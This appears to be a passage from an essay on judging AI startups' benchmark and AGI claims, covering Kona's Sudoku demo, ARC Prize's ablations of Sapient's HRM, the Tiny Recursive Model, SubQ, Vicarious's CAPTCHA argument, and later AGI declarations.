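Logical Intelligence knew about this method and prevented the language models from running code because they would otherwise have written and run a backtracking program. Its demonstration page describes that as a way to "cheat." The restriction makes sense for testing how well a language model can solve a puzzle by writing out its reasoning. But the company also argued that a type of model that can't handle Sudoku will not be able to supervise industrial control systems or large financial transactions. A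 language model could normally run code in those jobs, so the contest excluded the ability that matters most for that conclusion.

Logical Intelligence also trained Kona on Sudoku but gave the general-purpose language models no extra training on the game. The company said that Kona had never seen solved puzzles and had learned the structure of the rules. It also described a separate experiment in which the model learned from grids with half of the solution hidden. If Kona can discover rules from incomplete examples, it can do something a backtracking program can't, because a programmer has to give that program the rules. That would be the most interesting part of the result, but a contest with language models that weren't trained on Sudoku doesn't test it.

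A better comparison would have been with other small models trained on Sudoku. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, had already developed one called the Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly refines its answer. According to *Small Models Solve Hard Puzzles*, it beat large language models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at Sudoku and mazes. Since a different kind of model could also beat large language models at Sudoku, Kona's win is weak evidence that energy-based models have a special advantage.

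The demonstration was much easier to verify than Vicarious's 2013 video, because visitors could enter their own puzzles and compare the answers, and a Sudoku solution is easy to check. There is little reason to doubt that Kona solves most hard Sudoku puzzles quickly, but what the company concluded from this is doubtful.

### When a new test is worth trusting

Companies with unusual methods have a reasonable case for designing new tests, because with only established benchmarks they would have to compete at whatever the dominant methods already did well. An ordinary Breakout score doesn't measure how a player will cope with a moved paddle, and a simple count of detected anomalies gives no credit for an early warning. The new tests can also be useful to people with no interest in the company's product. Carrasco and colleagues, some of whom worked for the steelmaker ArcelorMittal, adapted Numenta's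 reward for early detection for use in predicting machine failures and replaced other parts of its scoring.

The easiest precaution is to include the simplest program that can do the task in the comparison. VERSES could have run Knuth's strategy on the same laptop as Genius, and Logical Intelligence could have run a backtracking program beside Kona. If the simple program does as well as the new system, the company can still claim to have solved the puzzle, but it needs a different test to support claims about reasoning. A low score for the simple program also helps the company. For example, Windowed Gaussian's score of 39.6 is some of the best evidence that Numenta's benchmark was not trivial as a whole.

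Giving stronger rivals a fair chance is harder, because a company's engineers know their own system best and have every reason to spend more time on it. Lavin and Ahmad adjusted two settings of Twitter's detector to improve its score. They left out another version from Twitter because it could not process some of the files, although they reported that it did worse on the files it could handle. Publishing the test lets rival developers correct any mistakes and submit better versions. Numenta did best on this point, and its benchmark is more than an advertisement because outsiders can beat the company on it.

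The correct answers should also rest on something other than the judgment of the people whose system is being tested. For one of their replacement files, Wu and Keogh chose an anomaly in a patient's pulse that was hard to see in the data. They knew it was real because a separate recording of the heart's electrical activity showed an abnormal beat at that moment. For another, they inserted a single step by a person's weak left foot into a recording of the right foot, and nine out of ten volunteers could find it by eye. A company could do the same to show that its test is difficult and fair.

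Ideally, outsiders would supply the test material too, but they may not be willing to. Wu and Keogh advertised for datasets on social media and wrote to hundreds of research groups that had published on anomaly detection, but received none. A startup may therefore have to build its own test. If so, it can at least settle the data, rival systems and scoring rules before it runs its own system, and publish results on an established benchmark as well as the new one.

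## An independent test that changed the explanation

Sapient Intelligence, a startup in Singapore, announced its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025 with a score on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test designed outside the company, and released the model's code. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, could therefore check the score on hidden puzzles and then examine which parts of the model contributed to it. The model kept most of its score on the hidden puzzles, but its hierarchical structure contributed little to that result.

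### How HRM revises an answer

Many language models work through a hard problem by writing out their steps. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this "a crutch." The paper's model, HRM, does its intermediate work on lists of numbers inside the network and produces only the finished answer.

It has two modules. The low-level module updates its list, z_L, at every step. The high-level module updates its own list, z_H, only after the low-level module has finished a round of steps:

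z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the puzzle, and f_L and f_H are small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. In Sapient's experiments, each cycle ran the low-level module twice and then the high-level module once. After two cycles, or six updates in total, HRM read its answer from z_H.

The six updates make up one segment. HRM can start another segment up to 16 times, each time using the numbers left over from the last one, so it can correct its earlier answer. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every segment and adjusts the network immediately. HRM also uses a learned signal to estimate whether to stop or continue.

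Wang and colleagues explain the two modules by analogy with the brain, in which some areas integrate information slowly and guide faster ones. They also compared HRM with recordings from the mouse cortex, using a measure called the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λ measures how much activity varies along one independent direction. If activity varies equally along two directions, the ratio is 2. If the amounts are 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2. After training on Sudoku, HRM's high-level module had a ratio of 90 and its low-level module had a ratio of 30, while the ratios in an untrained copy were about 41 and 42. Higher areas of the mouse cortex also have higher ratios than lower areas, by a factor of about 2.25, compared with 3 in the trained HRM.

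The untrained copy is a sensible control, and it shows that the difference comes from training. But the comparison can't show that the difference makes HRM good at puzzles, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Sapient was less careful in a press release carried by ACN Newswire, in which Guan Wang, its chief executive, said that the model "actually thinks and reasons like a person" and predicted that it would surpass human intelligence.

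### What 40% on ARC-AGI meant

An ARC-AGI task usually shows two or three pairs of colored grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private tasks of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The second version, ARC-AGI-2, is much harder for AI, but every task was solved by at least two members of the public.

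Developers can train on a public training set and measure their progress on a public evaluation set. In ARC-AGI-1, each of these sets has 400 tasks. ARC Prize also keeps a semi-private set offline. This set isn't fully private because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the company that runs it.

Sapient reported that its model HRM scored 40.3% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The company stressed that HRM had only 27 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, and had learned from about 1,000 examples.

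The examples were 960 tasks containing 3,988 pairs of grids. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) reports that rotating, flipping, shifting and recoloring them produced about 3.6 million training sequences. The paper also points out that HRM's parameter count of 27 million leaves out a table of 449 million learned numbers. HRM gives each altered version of a puzzle its own identifier, and the table stores 512 numbers for each of about 876,000 identifiers. The table holds 94% of the model's learned numbers. HRM uses only one entry at a time, so 27 million is a fair description of the network's size, but it understates how much the system stored about particular puzzles.

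The table is essential because HRM receives only the new grid and the identifier when it answers a test question, not the example pairs. It must have learned during training which rule goes with that identifier, so the training data included the example pairs from the evaluation tasks. This wasn't cheating, since the test answers were left out. But HRM can't attempt an unfamiliar puzzle until someone trains it on that puzzle's examples, whereas a person can start right away.

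### The verified score

ARC Prize published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* on August 15, 2025, about two months after the HRM paper. In its tests, HRM scored 32% on 100 semi-private tasks from ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on 120 from ARC-AGI-2.

The 32% score supports most of Sapient's claim. ARC Prize had not matched the two ARC-AGI-1 sets for difficulty, and it considered a drop of nine percentage points on the high side of normal variation. It would have expected about 10% or less if HRM had merely adapted to the public set. The hidden sample was also small, so the 95% Wilson interval for 32 successes in 100 is wide, from 24% to 42%, and just includes the announced score.

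The ARC-AGI-2 result was worse for Sapient, which had reported 5% on the public set but scored 2% in ARC Prize's test. ARC Prize had matched the two sets for difficulty, so the scores should have been similar. Two percent of 120 tasks is only two or three, too few to measure the difference precisely. ARC Prize did not regard the 2% score as meaningful progress.

### Which parts carried the score

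Sapient's paper had included one test of its claim about the method. When the team replaced HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score fell from 40% to 21%. Wang and colleagues credited the difference to HRM's hierarchical design and its mechanism for running a variable number of segments. Because their comparison changed both at once, readers could not tell which one had helped.

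ARC Prize isolated the effect of the architecture by putting an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters into Sapient's training program and leaving everything else unchanged, including the repeated segments. The table shows scores on the public evaluation set. Two of them come from *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), which gives exact figures for ARC Prize's experiments.

| Version | ARC-AGI-1 score |
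|---|---|
| Full HRM | 39% to 41% |
| Ordinary transformer, repeated segments kept | 35.7% |
| HRM trained with a single segment | 19% |
| HRM trained only on the 400 evaluation tasks | 31% |

The hierarchy added about 3 points and the repeated segments about 20. The 3 points may overstate the hierarchy's effect, because HRM used more computation than the transformer and ARC Prize had not tuned the transformer's settings. With only one segment, HRM and the transformer scored about the same. HRM trained with a single segment also scored close to Sapient's original 21% baseline, so most of the doubling in the HRM paper probably came from the repeated segments.

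The loop helped more during training than during puzzle solving. ARC Prize trained one model with up to 16 segments but allowed it only one at test time. It still scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one segment. Adding segments at test time helped much less. This fits poorly with the description of the system as reasoning its way to an answer through slow planning and fast execution.

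The third experiment tested how much HRM had learned from other puzzles by removing the 400 public training tasks and 160 related ones. The score fell by about 10 points, so about three-quarters of it came from training on examples of the same tasks HRM faced in the test. ARC Prize suspected that the score would fall further, to about 21%, if HRM trained on each task separately, but did not have time to try this. It also found that 300 altered versions of each task worked almost as well as the 1,000 Sapient had used.

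A second team reached the same conclusion about the hierarchy on a different puzzle. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the high-level module and expanded the low-level one from four layers to eight. On Sudoku, this plain version did as well as the original or slightly better, and it trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. HRM's extra computation therefore did not improve accuracy there. Poggio works at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines and is not hostile to ideas from neuroscience.

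### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau redesigned the system as the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces HRM's two four-layer networks with a single two-layer network of about 7 million parameters, plus the same kind of identifier table. TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. In ARC Prize's own tests on the hidden sets, it scored 40% and 6.2% at about $2 per task, beating HRM on both with a network a quarter of the size.

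In her simpler interpretation, the high-level list of numbers is the current answer, and the low-level list is something like working notes. The network also updates the notes several times before using them to revise the answer. If she is right, the mouse comparison may have an ordinary explanation, because a complete Sudoku answer could easily vary along more directions than the notes behind it.

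Her ablations used Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles with 1,000 training examples:

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with two separate networks | 82.4% |
| TRM with one list of numbers | 71.9% |
| TRM with seven lists | 77.6% |
| TRM with HRM's shortened training calculation | 56.5% |

The last row accounts for most of the improvement. To adjust a network, a training program works backward from the error through the calculations that produced it. HRM went back only through the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues defended this shortcut partly by arguing that the brain is unlikely to replay its whole history to learn, and partly with a theorem about networks that have settled into a stable state. Jolicoeur-Martineau objected that HRM stops too early to have settled. TRM goes back through a full round of seven updates and solves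 31 percentage points more puzzles. The shortcut saves memory, and TRM ran out of memory when she made the rounds much longer. But the shortcut, which Sapient had presented as brain-like, apparently limited HRM's performance.

Sapient was right that keeping two separate lists helps, at least on Sudoku. TRM still keeps two lists and updates one more often than the other, and its score dropped by 15 points when an ablation left it with only one. But TRM shows that the separation needs neither two networks nor a hierarchy of abstract and detailed thinking.

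Like HRM, TRM depends on identifiers. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the copy trained by ARC Prize got nothing right when given a blank or random identifier instead of the correct one. Voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added about 11 percentage points to its first-guess accuracy. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes a partial workaround, in which a model already trained on 1,280 public tasks is briefly trained further on new ones. This model scored 6.67% on semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks within the computing limits of ARC Prize's 2025 competition.

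Later work has mostly supported the idea that repetition is the important factor. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five designs. HRM and two recurrent transformers without its hierarchy steadily corrected their answers over 16 steps, while a plain transformer continued to get more than 30 cells wrong.

The claim about the result held up at a lower score, 32% instead of 40%, but the claim about the method did not hold up in its original form. Outsiders established both points within about two months, and a better model followed in October. Vicarious's readers had waited four years just to learn the method. Peer review had little to do with this difference, since ARC Prize worked from a preprint and public code.

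### Sapient's later evidence

ARC Prize thanked Sapient's researchers for cooperating with the analysis. When asked about the identifiers, the researchers said that in earlier versions they had given the model the example pairs instead. They said this worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but identifiers did significantly better on the small ARC set. ARC Prize did not test this explanation.

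In November 2025, three months after the ablations, Fortune (2025) reported that the company's founders still believed HRM could "surpass transformers entirely." *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), released in May 2026, is the closest thing to a technical reply. It applies the two-module design to language, in a model that has about 1 billion parameters and cost $1,472 to train. The paper compares this model with other designs that used about the same amount of training computation, which addresses one weakness of ARC Prize's transformer test.

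On DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, HRM-Text scored 82.2%. A transformer three times as large scored 77.0%, and two designs that repeat their calculations without HRM's hierarchy scored 76.2% and 79.9%. The last two comparisons are the important ones because they show how well repetition works alone. HRM-Text also beat a 1-billion-parameter TRM, which was unstable in training. At 0.6 billion parameters, TRM scored slightly higher than HRM-Text on DROP, 79.9% to 78.1%, but used twice as much computation.

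This is the best evidence so far that the two-module design is useful, but it is the company's own comparison, in a different field from the original claim. Much of the model's performance came from two other choices. Sapient trained it only to answer instructions, not to predict all the training text, and let it read each instruction in both directions. On DROP, these two changes raised an ordinary transformer's score from 38.2% to 75.3%, and switching to HRM added another 7 points.

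HRM-Text also used 100 to 900 times less training data than well-known open models with similar scores. But some of that data consists of answers derived from other AI systems, and the comparison leaves out what it took to build those systems. None of the experiments tests whether the design works because it resembles a brain. The new version also moves away from one brain-inspired feature, since its training calculation eventually goes back through five updates instead of two.

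### What such tests cost and what they miss

ARC Prize's two scoring runs cost $148.50 (for ARC-AGI-1) and $201. Each run included training, because HRM had to train on the hidden tasks' examples before it could attempt the tasks. An ablation usually needs a new training run for every variation, so 20 variations at $148.50 each would cost about $3,000, which is very little for a company and affordable for many university groups. Sudoku experiments cost even less. Ge and colleagues, for example, completed a run in under two hours on one graphics chip.

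An ablation can be uninformative if its budget is too small. Neri and colleagues tested whether adding another level of repetition would improve HRM, TRM and a related model on ARC-AGI-1. They had one graphics chip and a budget far below that of the original studies. Every version, including the unmodified ones, solved almost no puzzles, so they couldn't tell whether the idea worked. Jolicoeur-Martineau had trained TRM for ARC-AGI on four high-end chips for about three days, which would cost about $580 at the $2 per chip-hour that Sapient assumed for HRM-Text.

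Anyone with the money and the code can run ablations, but only ARC Prize can test a system on its hidden tasks. ARC Prize requires the system to be open source, cost less than $10,000 to run and finish within 12 hours. A startup that keeps its code secret cannot get this kind of check, and publishing the code does not guarantee one. Submissions to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* are mostly self-reported, and the organization says it will verify them independently only in exceptional cases. It examined HRM because discussions of the paper had drawn over 4 million views on social media, so a similarly mistaken explanation in a less famous paper might have gone uncorrected for years.

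ARC Prize also had interests of its own. Konstantin Schürholt, who led the analysis, works at Ndea, an AGI startup with the same founders as ARC Prize and a different approach from Sapient's. This is less worrying because ARC Prize published its code and Ge and colleagues separately obtained a similar result.

A third party's testing program can distort a score too. In 2026 OpenAI reported that two settings had tripled its scores on ARC-AGI-3, a newer version of the test. The original program had discarded the model's private reasoning between moves and cut off older parts of the record, which made it hard for the model to learn from what it had already tried. The people who build a system may know how to run it properly, but they also have an incentive to adjust the settings until the score improves.

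Ablations that remove one part at a time can also miss interactions. The value of HRM's hierarchy depended on the number of segments, so a more thorough study would vary both across several training runs.

### SubQ and the request for independent proof

In May 2026 a Miami startup called Subquadratic made a similar claim but released much less. It announced a language model, SubQ, and said that the model's computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. A transformer, as The Next Web explains, compares every word in a text with every other word, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons.

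According to *Miami startup Subquadratic claims 1,000x AI efficiency gain with SubQ model*, the company claimed to have reduced this part of the work almost a thousandfold at 12 million tokens (words and word fragments). An ordinary transformer would compare each token with up to 12 million others, and a thousandfold reduction would leave about 12,000. Skipping comparisons is easy, but skipping only those that don't matter is difficult, so a test has to measure accuracy as well as computation.

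Subquadratic published its own benchmark results but kept the model closed, and researchers asked for independent proof. The engineer Dan McAteer wrote that SubQ was "either the biggest breakthrough since the Transformer... or it's AI Theranos," a reference to the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. About a month later, Subquadratic released more details and an evaluation by an outside company, Appen.

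The Next Web wrote that the results of that evaluation backed up much of the claim. *Subquadratic Claims to Have Solved the Transformer Bottleneck* says that they supported some of it, and that SubQ matched leading models on some important tasks but apparently not others. Subquadratic had also run each competing model only once per setting because of the cost, so small differences between them mean little.

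The comparison with Theranos now looks unfair, but the requests for proof were reasonable, since they led to better evidence within weeks. The outside evaluation mainly concerns the claimed results, though. Without the model's weights or code, other researchers can't swap in a simpler method of choosing comparisons and see how much of SubQ's performance remains. ARC Prize was able to make that kind of substitution with HRM, which changed the explanation for HRM's performance.

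## From one result to a claim about general intelligence

An ablation can show which part of a system produced a score, but not whether the score is a step toward AGI. That also depends on what general intelligence is and how researchers might achieve it, so a company that claims generality has to argue for it.

### Vicarious's argument from CAPTCHAs to AGI

Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix never set out their argument in one place, but their statements from 2013 amount to this:

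1. A program that can read any CAPTCHA must have a general way to pick out shapes that vary, overlap and sit in clutter.
2. Finding a general way to do this requires understanding how the brain does it.
3. An algorithm that solves vision in general is a general AI.

They concluded that a program that reads CAPTCHAs is a step toward general AI. Even if all three statements are true, picking out shapes is only part of vision. George allowed for this gap by calling CAPTCHAs a stepping stone.

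George told Popular Science that CAPTCHAs were "representative of many of the problems you see in general perception," such as variation, clutter and overlap. That is true, but it shows only that a program with general vision could read CAPTCHAs. George needed to show the reverse, that a program able to read CAPTCHAs must have general vision. Such a program might instead use a method that works only on CAPTCHAs.

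The best support for George's position comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whom Vicarious cited in 2017 for the idea that the central problem in AI is to understand the letter A. Hofstadter's *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics* (1982) responded to Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who had solved Mastermind. Knuth's program drew letters according to adjustable settings, which Hofstadter called knobs. One of Knuth's demonstrations used 28 of them.

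Hofstadter argued that no machine with a finite number of knobs could produce every possible A and nothing else. He showed 56 capital A's from a typeface catalog and challenged readers to find a set of geometric features common to all of them. The A in a typeface called Stop appears to be neither open at the bottom nor closed at the top. Some A's have no crossbar, and others have two or three. An engineer can add a knob for each new design, but designers will keep inventing others.

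Hofstadter compared the category of A's to what logicians call a productive set. Any program that lists only members of such a set leaves some out, although more complex programs can come closer. The truths of arithmetic form such a set, by Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Hofstadter called the comparison a metaphor, not something he could prove. He added that listing every A is easy if mistakes don't matter, since a program can print every pattern of black and white dots. A grid of 10 × 10 dots has 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Rejecting the ones that aren't A's is the hard part, and a program that reads letters has to do that too.

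If Hofstadter is right, a program can recognize letters as flexibly as people do only if it understands something about the ideas behind them, which might require much of the rest of human intelligence. But CAPTCHAs are a poor example of his point, because the program that generates a website's CAPTCHAs chooses fonts, distortions and clutter from fixed ranges, and a CAPTCHA reader has to handle only the A's that those settings allow. "Any CAPTCHA" could instead mean every style that people might ever invent, which would be much harder, and Vicarious's software had already failed at that when John Bohannon sent a chessboard pattern. Vicarious acknowledged in 2017 that it was "still far from having solved" Hofstadter's challenge.

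In *Letter Spirit*, Hofstadter and McGraw (1993) complained that research on character recognition ignored the interesting question of what makes an "a" an "a." They wanted a program that could take one or a few letters in a new style and design the rest of the alphabet to match. If the crossbar of a "t" is unusually high, for example, the program has to make a comparable change to a letter with no crossbar. Hofstadter and McGraw used only straight segments on a grid of 21 points to avoid curves and other details of low-level vision. CAPTCHAs are hard for nearly the opposite reason, since their letters are usually ordinary ones that are hard for a program to detect.

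The claim that a solution requires understanding the brain is weaker. Vicarious called the human brain "the only known successful implementation of common sense," which makes it a sensible place to look for ideas. But other approaches may also work, and Google's network read 99.8% of the hardest reCAPTCHAs without a theory of the cortex. George could fairly reply that he meant solving CAPTCHAs in a general way, and that networks trained on one style usually failed on others. But Le and colleagues at Oxford made their networks less brittle just by varying the training puzzles. George may well have needed neuroscience to find his own solution, but that doesn't mean everyone would.

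The remaining claim is that general vision would be general AI. Vicarious gave the best argument for it in its 2017 post. People who hear that Sally hammered a nail into the floor can picture the scene and say that the nail is vertical. If vision includes imagining situations and predicting what would happen in them, a program that solved vision would have a good deal of common sense. Luis von Ahn, though skeptical of the company, told Scientific American that many AI researchers spent most of their time on perception, and that people believed human intelligence derived from the visual cortex.

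However, the argument then relies on two meanings of "vision." The narrow one is finding and identifying objects. Reading CAPTCHAs may be progress on that, but a hawk does it very well without being generally intelligent. Vicarious made a similar point against deep learning when it wrote that ants are superhuman at tunneling but their brains "tell us little about general intelligence." Solving vision in the broad sense might well amount to general intelligence, but reading distorted letters would be a very small part of solving it.

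A chain of plausible statements can also be much less plausible than any one of them. If a reader gives the first of three statements a probability of 60%, and each later one 60% if those before it are true, the reader's probability that all three are true should be only 0.6³, or about 22%. RCN could still be a step toward AGI for some other reason.

### Four criticisms of such claims

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of the "first-step fallacy," which is treating limited early success as evidence that the same path leads all the way to the goal. He credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and compared the mistake to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by continuing. Dustin Moskovitz came close to this mistake when he said that Vicarious had crossed a "milestone," since a milestone marks progress along a road to a known destination.

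A company can answer this criticism by announcing its next goal and then meeting it. In 2013 Phoenix told *Popular Science* that Vicarious was working on recognizing animals in photographs. Four years later, the main results in Vicarious's *Science* paper were still about letters and digits.

Dreyfus went further and concluded that there was no reason to think AI research was making progress toward AI at all. That conclusion now looks wrong. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, and robots have since beaten amateurs at it. Predicting the next word of a text also once looked like a narrow task, but it led to large language models that can write essays and prove theorems. The first-step fallacy therefore justifies doubting that an early result proves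 much, but it is a poor reason to predict that the research will fail.

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized programmers for calling a procedure UNDERSTAND and then assuming that it understood something. He suggested using a meaningless label such as G0034 and seeing whether the program still looked impressive. Vicarious's "recursive cortical network" would have had the same scores under the name "layered shape model," but fewer readers would have connected it with human-level AI. Research on the cortex did influence the design, so the name had some basis. Sapient's "Hierarchical Reasoning Model" is a clearer case of a misleading name, since the hierarchy contributed little to its ARC-AGI score.

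Rodney Brooks's 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* describes the error of assuming that a program has human competence because it performs one task. In his example, a program that captions a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park may be unable to say what shape a Frisbee is or roughly how far a person can throw one, though a person who gave the same caption usually could.

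Phoenix encouraged this error when he called reading CAPTCHAs a "distinctively human act of perception." A person who can read CAPTCHAs can also read house numbers and discuss what the words mean. Vicarious's software could not read the Street View numerals, and Popular Science pointed out that a CAPTCHA-breaker cannot hold a conversation. Von Ahn told the magazine that breaking a CAPTCHA "does not imply the thing thinks like a human." Avoiding the error requires testing software for the abilities that normally accompany the task in people. RCN had some of them, such as separating overlapping letters and filling in hidden parts.

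François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline,

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)].

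Generalization difficulty is high when the test situations differ a lot from those in training. A task contributes nothing if the system never reaches the required level of skill. Chollet's full version also weights each task by its value and measures information by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. No general procedure can calculate that length, so the definition is mainly a guide to designing tests.

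Phoenix's remark that people do not need "10,000 examples of a deer or a snake" fits this definition, and data efficiency is the best part of Vicarious's case. But the definition also counts the prior knowledge that designers build in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has a difficulty of 50. A neural network with 10 units of prior knowledge learns it from 1,000 units of experience, so its efficiency is 50/(10 + 1,000), or about 0.05. A program like RCN, with 200 units of prior knowledge, learns it from 5 units of experience, so its efficiency is 50/(200 + 5), or about 0.24. The RCN-like program needs 1/200 as much experience but is only about five times as efficient.

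The average also depends on how many of the tasks a program can learn. If there are ten such tasks and the RCN-like program can learn only one, its average falls to 0.024, while a network that learns all ten equally well still averages 0.05. RCN's assumptions about contours and surfaces help with letters but not with QR codes, so its data efficiency on CAPTCHAs is weak evidence of its average over a wide range of tasks.

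In its 2017 post, Vicarious quoted AI policy researcher Miles Brundage's observation that progress so far had mostly produced general methods for building narrow systems, not general systems. Vicarious used this to criticize deep learning, but it also applies to RCN, because the company reached 90% only by optimizing the model for one style of CAPTCHA.

### AGI by the company's own definition

Kimera Systems, a startup in Oregon, announced an AGI without presenting an argument for it. insideHPC's *Kimera Systems Delivers Nigel* (2016) repeated the company's description of Nigel, a software assistant for phones, as the first commercial "human-like intelligence technology" for connected devices. Mounir Shita, the chief executive, began work on his single-algorithm approach in 2005 and launched a private test of Nigel in August 2016 at a "birthday party" in Portland.

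Kimera offered two examples of what Nigel could do. In an internal test, someone missing from a meeting texted a colleague, "Is everyone there?" Nigel checked the others' locations and calendars and replied, "Everyone is here except you," according to GeekWire's *KImera's Nigel is born*. In the second, users took their phones to the movies, and Nigel learned to dim and silence the phones when people entered a cinema. Kimera Systems' *Nigel Artificial Intelligence Learns Common Sense via Observation* called this an achievement that came "decades before many experts believe it will be possible."

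Kimera did not report how many users or cinemas the test included, or how many mistakes Nigel made. It said that Nigel had no special programming for the test, but also that the testers received "some guidance," which it did not describe. The obvious baseline is a program that records how often people silence their phones in each type of place and silences them automatically wherever people do so more than half the time. That program would also pass the cinema test without being an AGI. Without a comparison to such a baseline, the test provides almost no evidence of common sense.

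The definition was also too loose to be very useful. GeekWire explained AGI as the ability to deal with uncertainty and act independently in unpredictable real-world circumstances, which a robot vacuum cleaner can do. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked GeekWire: "What can 'Nigel' actually do?" and "How do we evaluate it?" In a later announcement, Kimera Systems said that it would expand the test to many more users, and Shita predicted that Nigel would eventually act as a "digital mind," but Nigel never became a widely used product.

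Integral AI was more explicit in December 2025, when it announced "the world's first AGI-capable model" and gave three criteria for AGI. The system must teach itself entirely new skills in new domains without existing datasets or human help, do so without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects, and use no more energy to learn a skill than a person would.

Outsiders could at least check the energy criterion. A human brain uses about 20 watts and a whole body at rest about 100, so someone who learns a skill in 100 hours uses 2 kilowatt-hours if only the brain counts, or 10 if the whole body does. A high-end AI chip that draws 700 watts would use the smaller amount in about 3 hours and the larger in about 14. Integral AI would also have to say whether its total includes the energy for earlier training. A similar question applies to the human total, which could include the energy used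 during childhood. The safety criterion is much harder to verify, because no finite series of tests can rule out every side effect.

The criteria do not specify how many skills the system must learn or how well, even though breadth makes an intelligence general. A robot that efficiently and safely taught itself a few simple skills might qualify. "AGI-capable" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that a model is already an AGI or that it might become one.

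Integral AI also said that its design mirrored the layers of the neocortex and that tests had shown "unprecedented adaptability," particularly in robots. The public evidence was much thinner. *The First AGI Model Is Here*, an article on the AI site Stork.AI, described short clips of a program navigating software, controlling toy robots and solving limited puzzles, with no standard benchmarks or ablations. Danaylov (2025), however, in *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, called the AGI announcement "a credible claim" after interviewing the chief executive. But an interview can show only that an idea is interesting and that its author can explain it well.

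*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AGI should match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition that researchers can test separately. Its 33 authors include Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of large language models, so they did not write the definition to suit one company's product.

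Declarations of AGI are no longer limited to small companies with unusual methods. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). His statement was vaguer than Integral AI's announcement, which included criteria. The important difference is that customers can try Astra on tasks they choose, so they can learn what it does whether or not they accept the label.

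The consulting firm Forrester also declared that AGI had arrived, in a report titled *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester relied on criteria it had published in August 2025 and accused critics such as Marcus of moving the goalposts toward superintelligence. Publishing the criteria first helped guard against changing the standard later. But Forrester both set the criteria and judged whether they had been met, much as VERSES AI did when it judged itself close enough to AGI to ask for OpenAI's help.

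### Tests that people named in advance

In 2013 von Ahn said a program would impress him if it could identify what was in an arbitrary picture, but that this ability still would not show that the program thought like a human.

Deep learning partly met this standard about a year later. In November 2014, researchers at Google and Stanford presented systems that wrote captions for photographs. Google's system used a convolutional network to turn the picture into a list of numbers and a recurrent network to turn those numbers into a sentence, one word at a time. On one set of photographs, it scored 59 on a measure of how closely its words matched human captions, while people scored about 69. But these systems often failed on unusual scenes, so they could not reliably describe an arbitrary picture. OpenAI's GPT-4, whose image features became available to ChatGPT users in September 2023, came much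 closer. It could describe most ordinary pictures and answer questions about them, though it made some errors.

These systems came from the approach that Phoenix had dismissed as brute force, and none of them used RCN. Vicarious warned in its 2017 post that captioning systems could "give the impression that perception is a solved problem." That was reasonable at the time, given how easily the systems failed, but it would have been more persuasive if Vicarious had shown RCN describing the pictures that those systems got wrong.

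Phoenix named a harder test when he told Bohannon that a robot should be able to prepare a meal in any kitchen. Vicarious did turn to robotics, and in 2019 its researchers described a system in *Science Robotics* that worked out a task from pairs of simple before-and-after pictures and had robot arms carry it out with real objects. Unlike a CAPTCHA reader, it could apply an idea such as "put the green things on the right" to objects it had not seen in training. The researchers also kept studying the brain, and in 2021 they published a model of how the hippocampus could build mental maps.

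The company's commercial work was more conventional. It was supplying robots for jobs too varied for traditional automation when Intrinsic bought it in 2022. Vicarious never publicly showed a robot cooking a meal in a kitchen that an outsider had chosen. Another startup, Physical Intelligence, came closer in April 2025 with robots that tidied kitchens they had not seen in training. Its system built on a large model trained on images and text, so this progress also came from mainstream AI.

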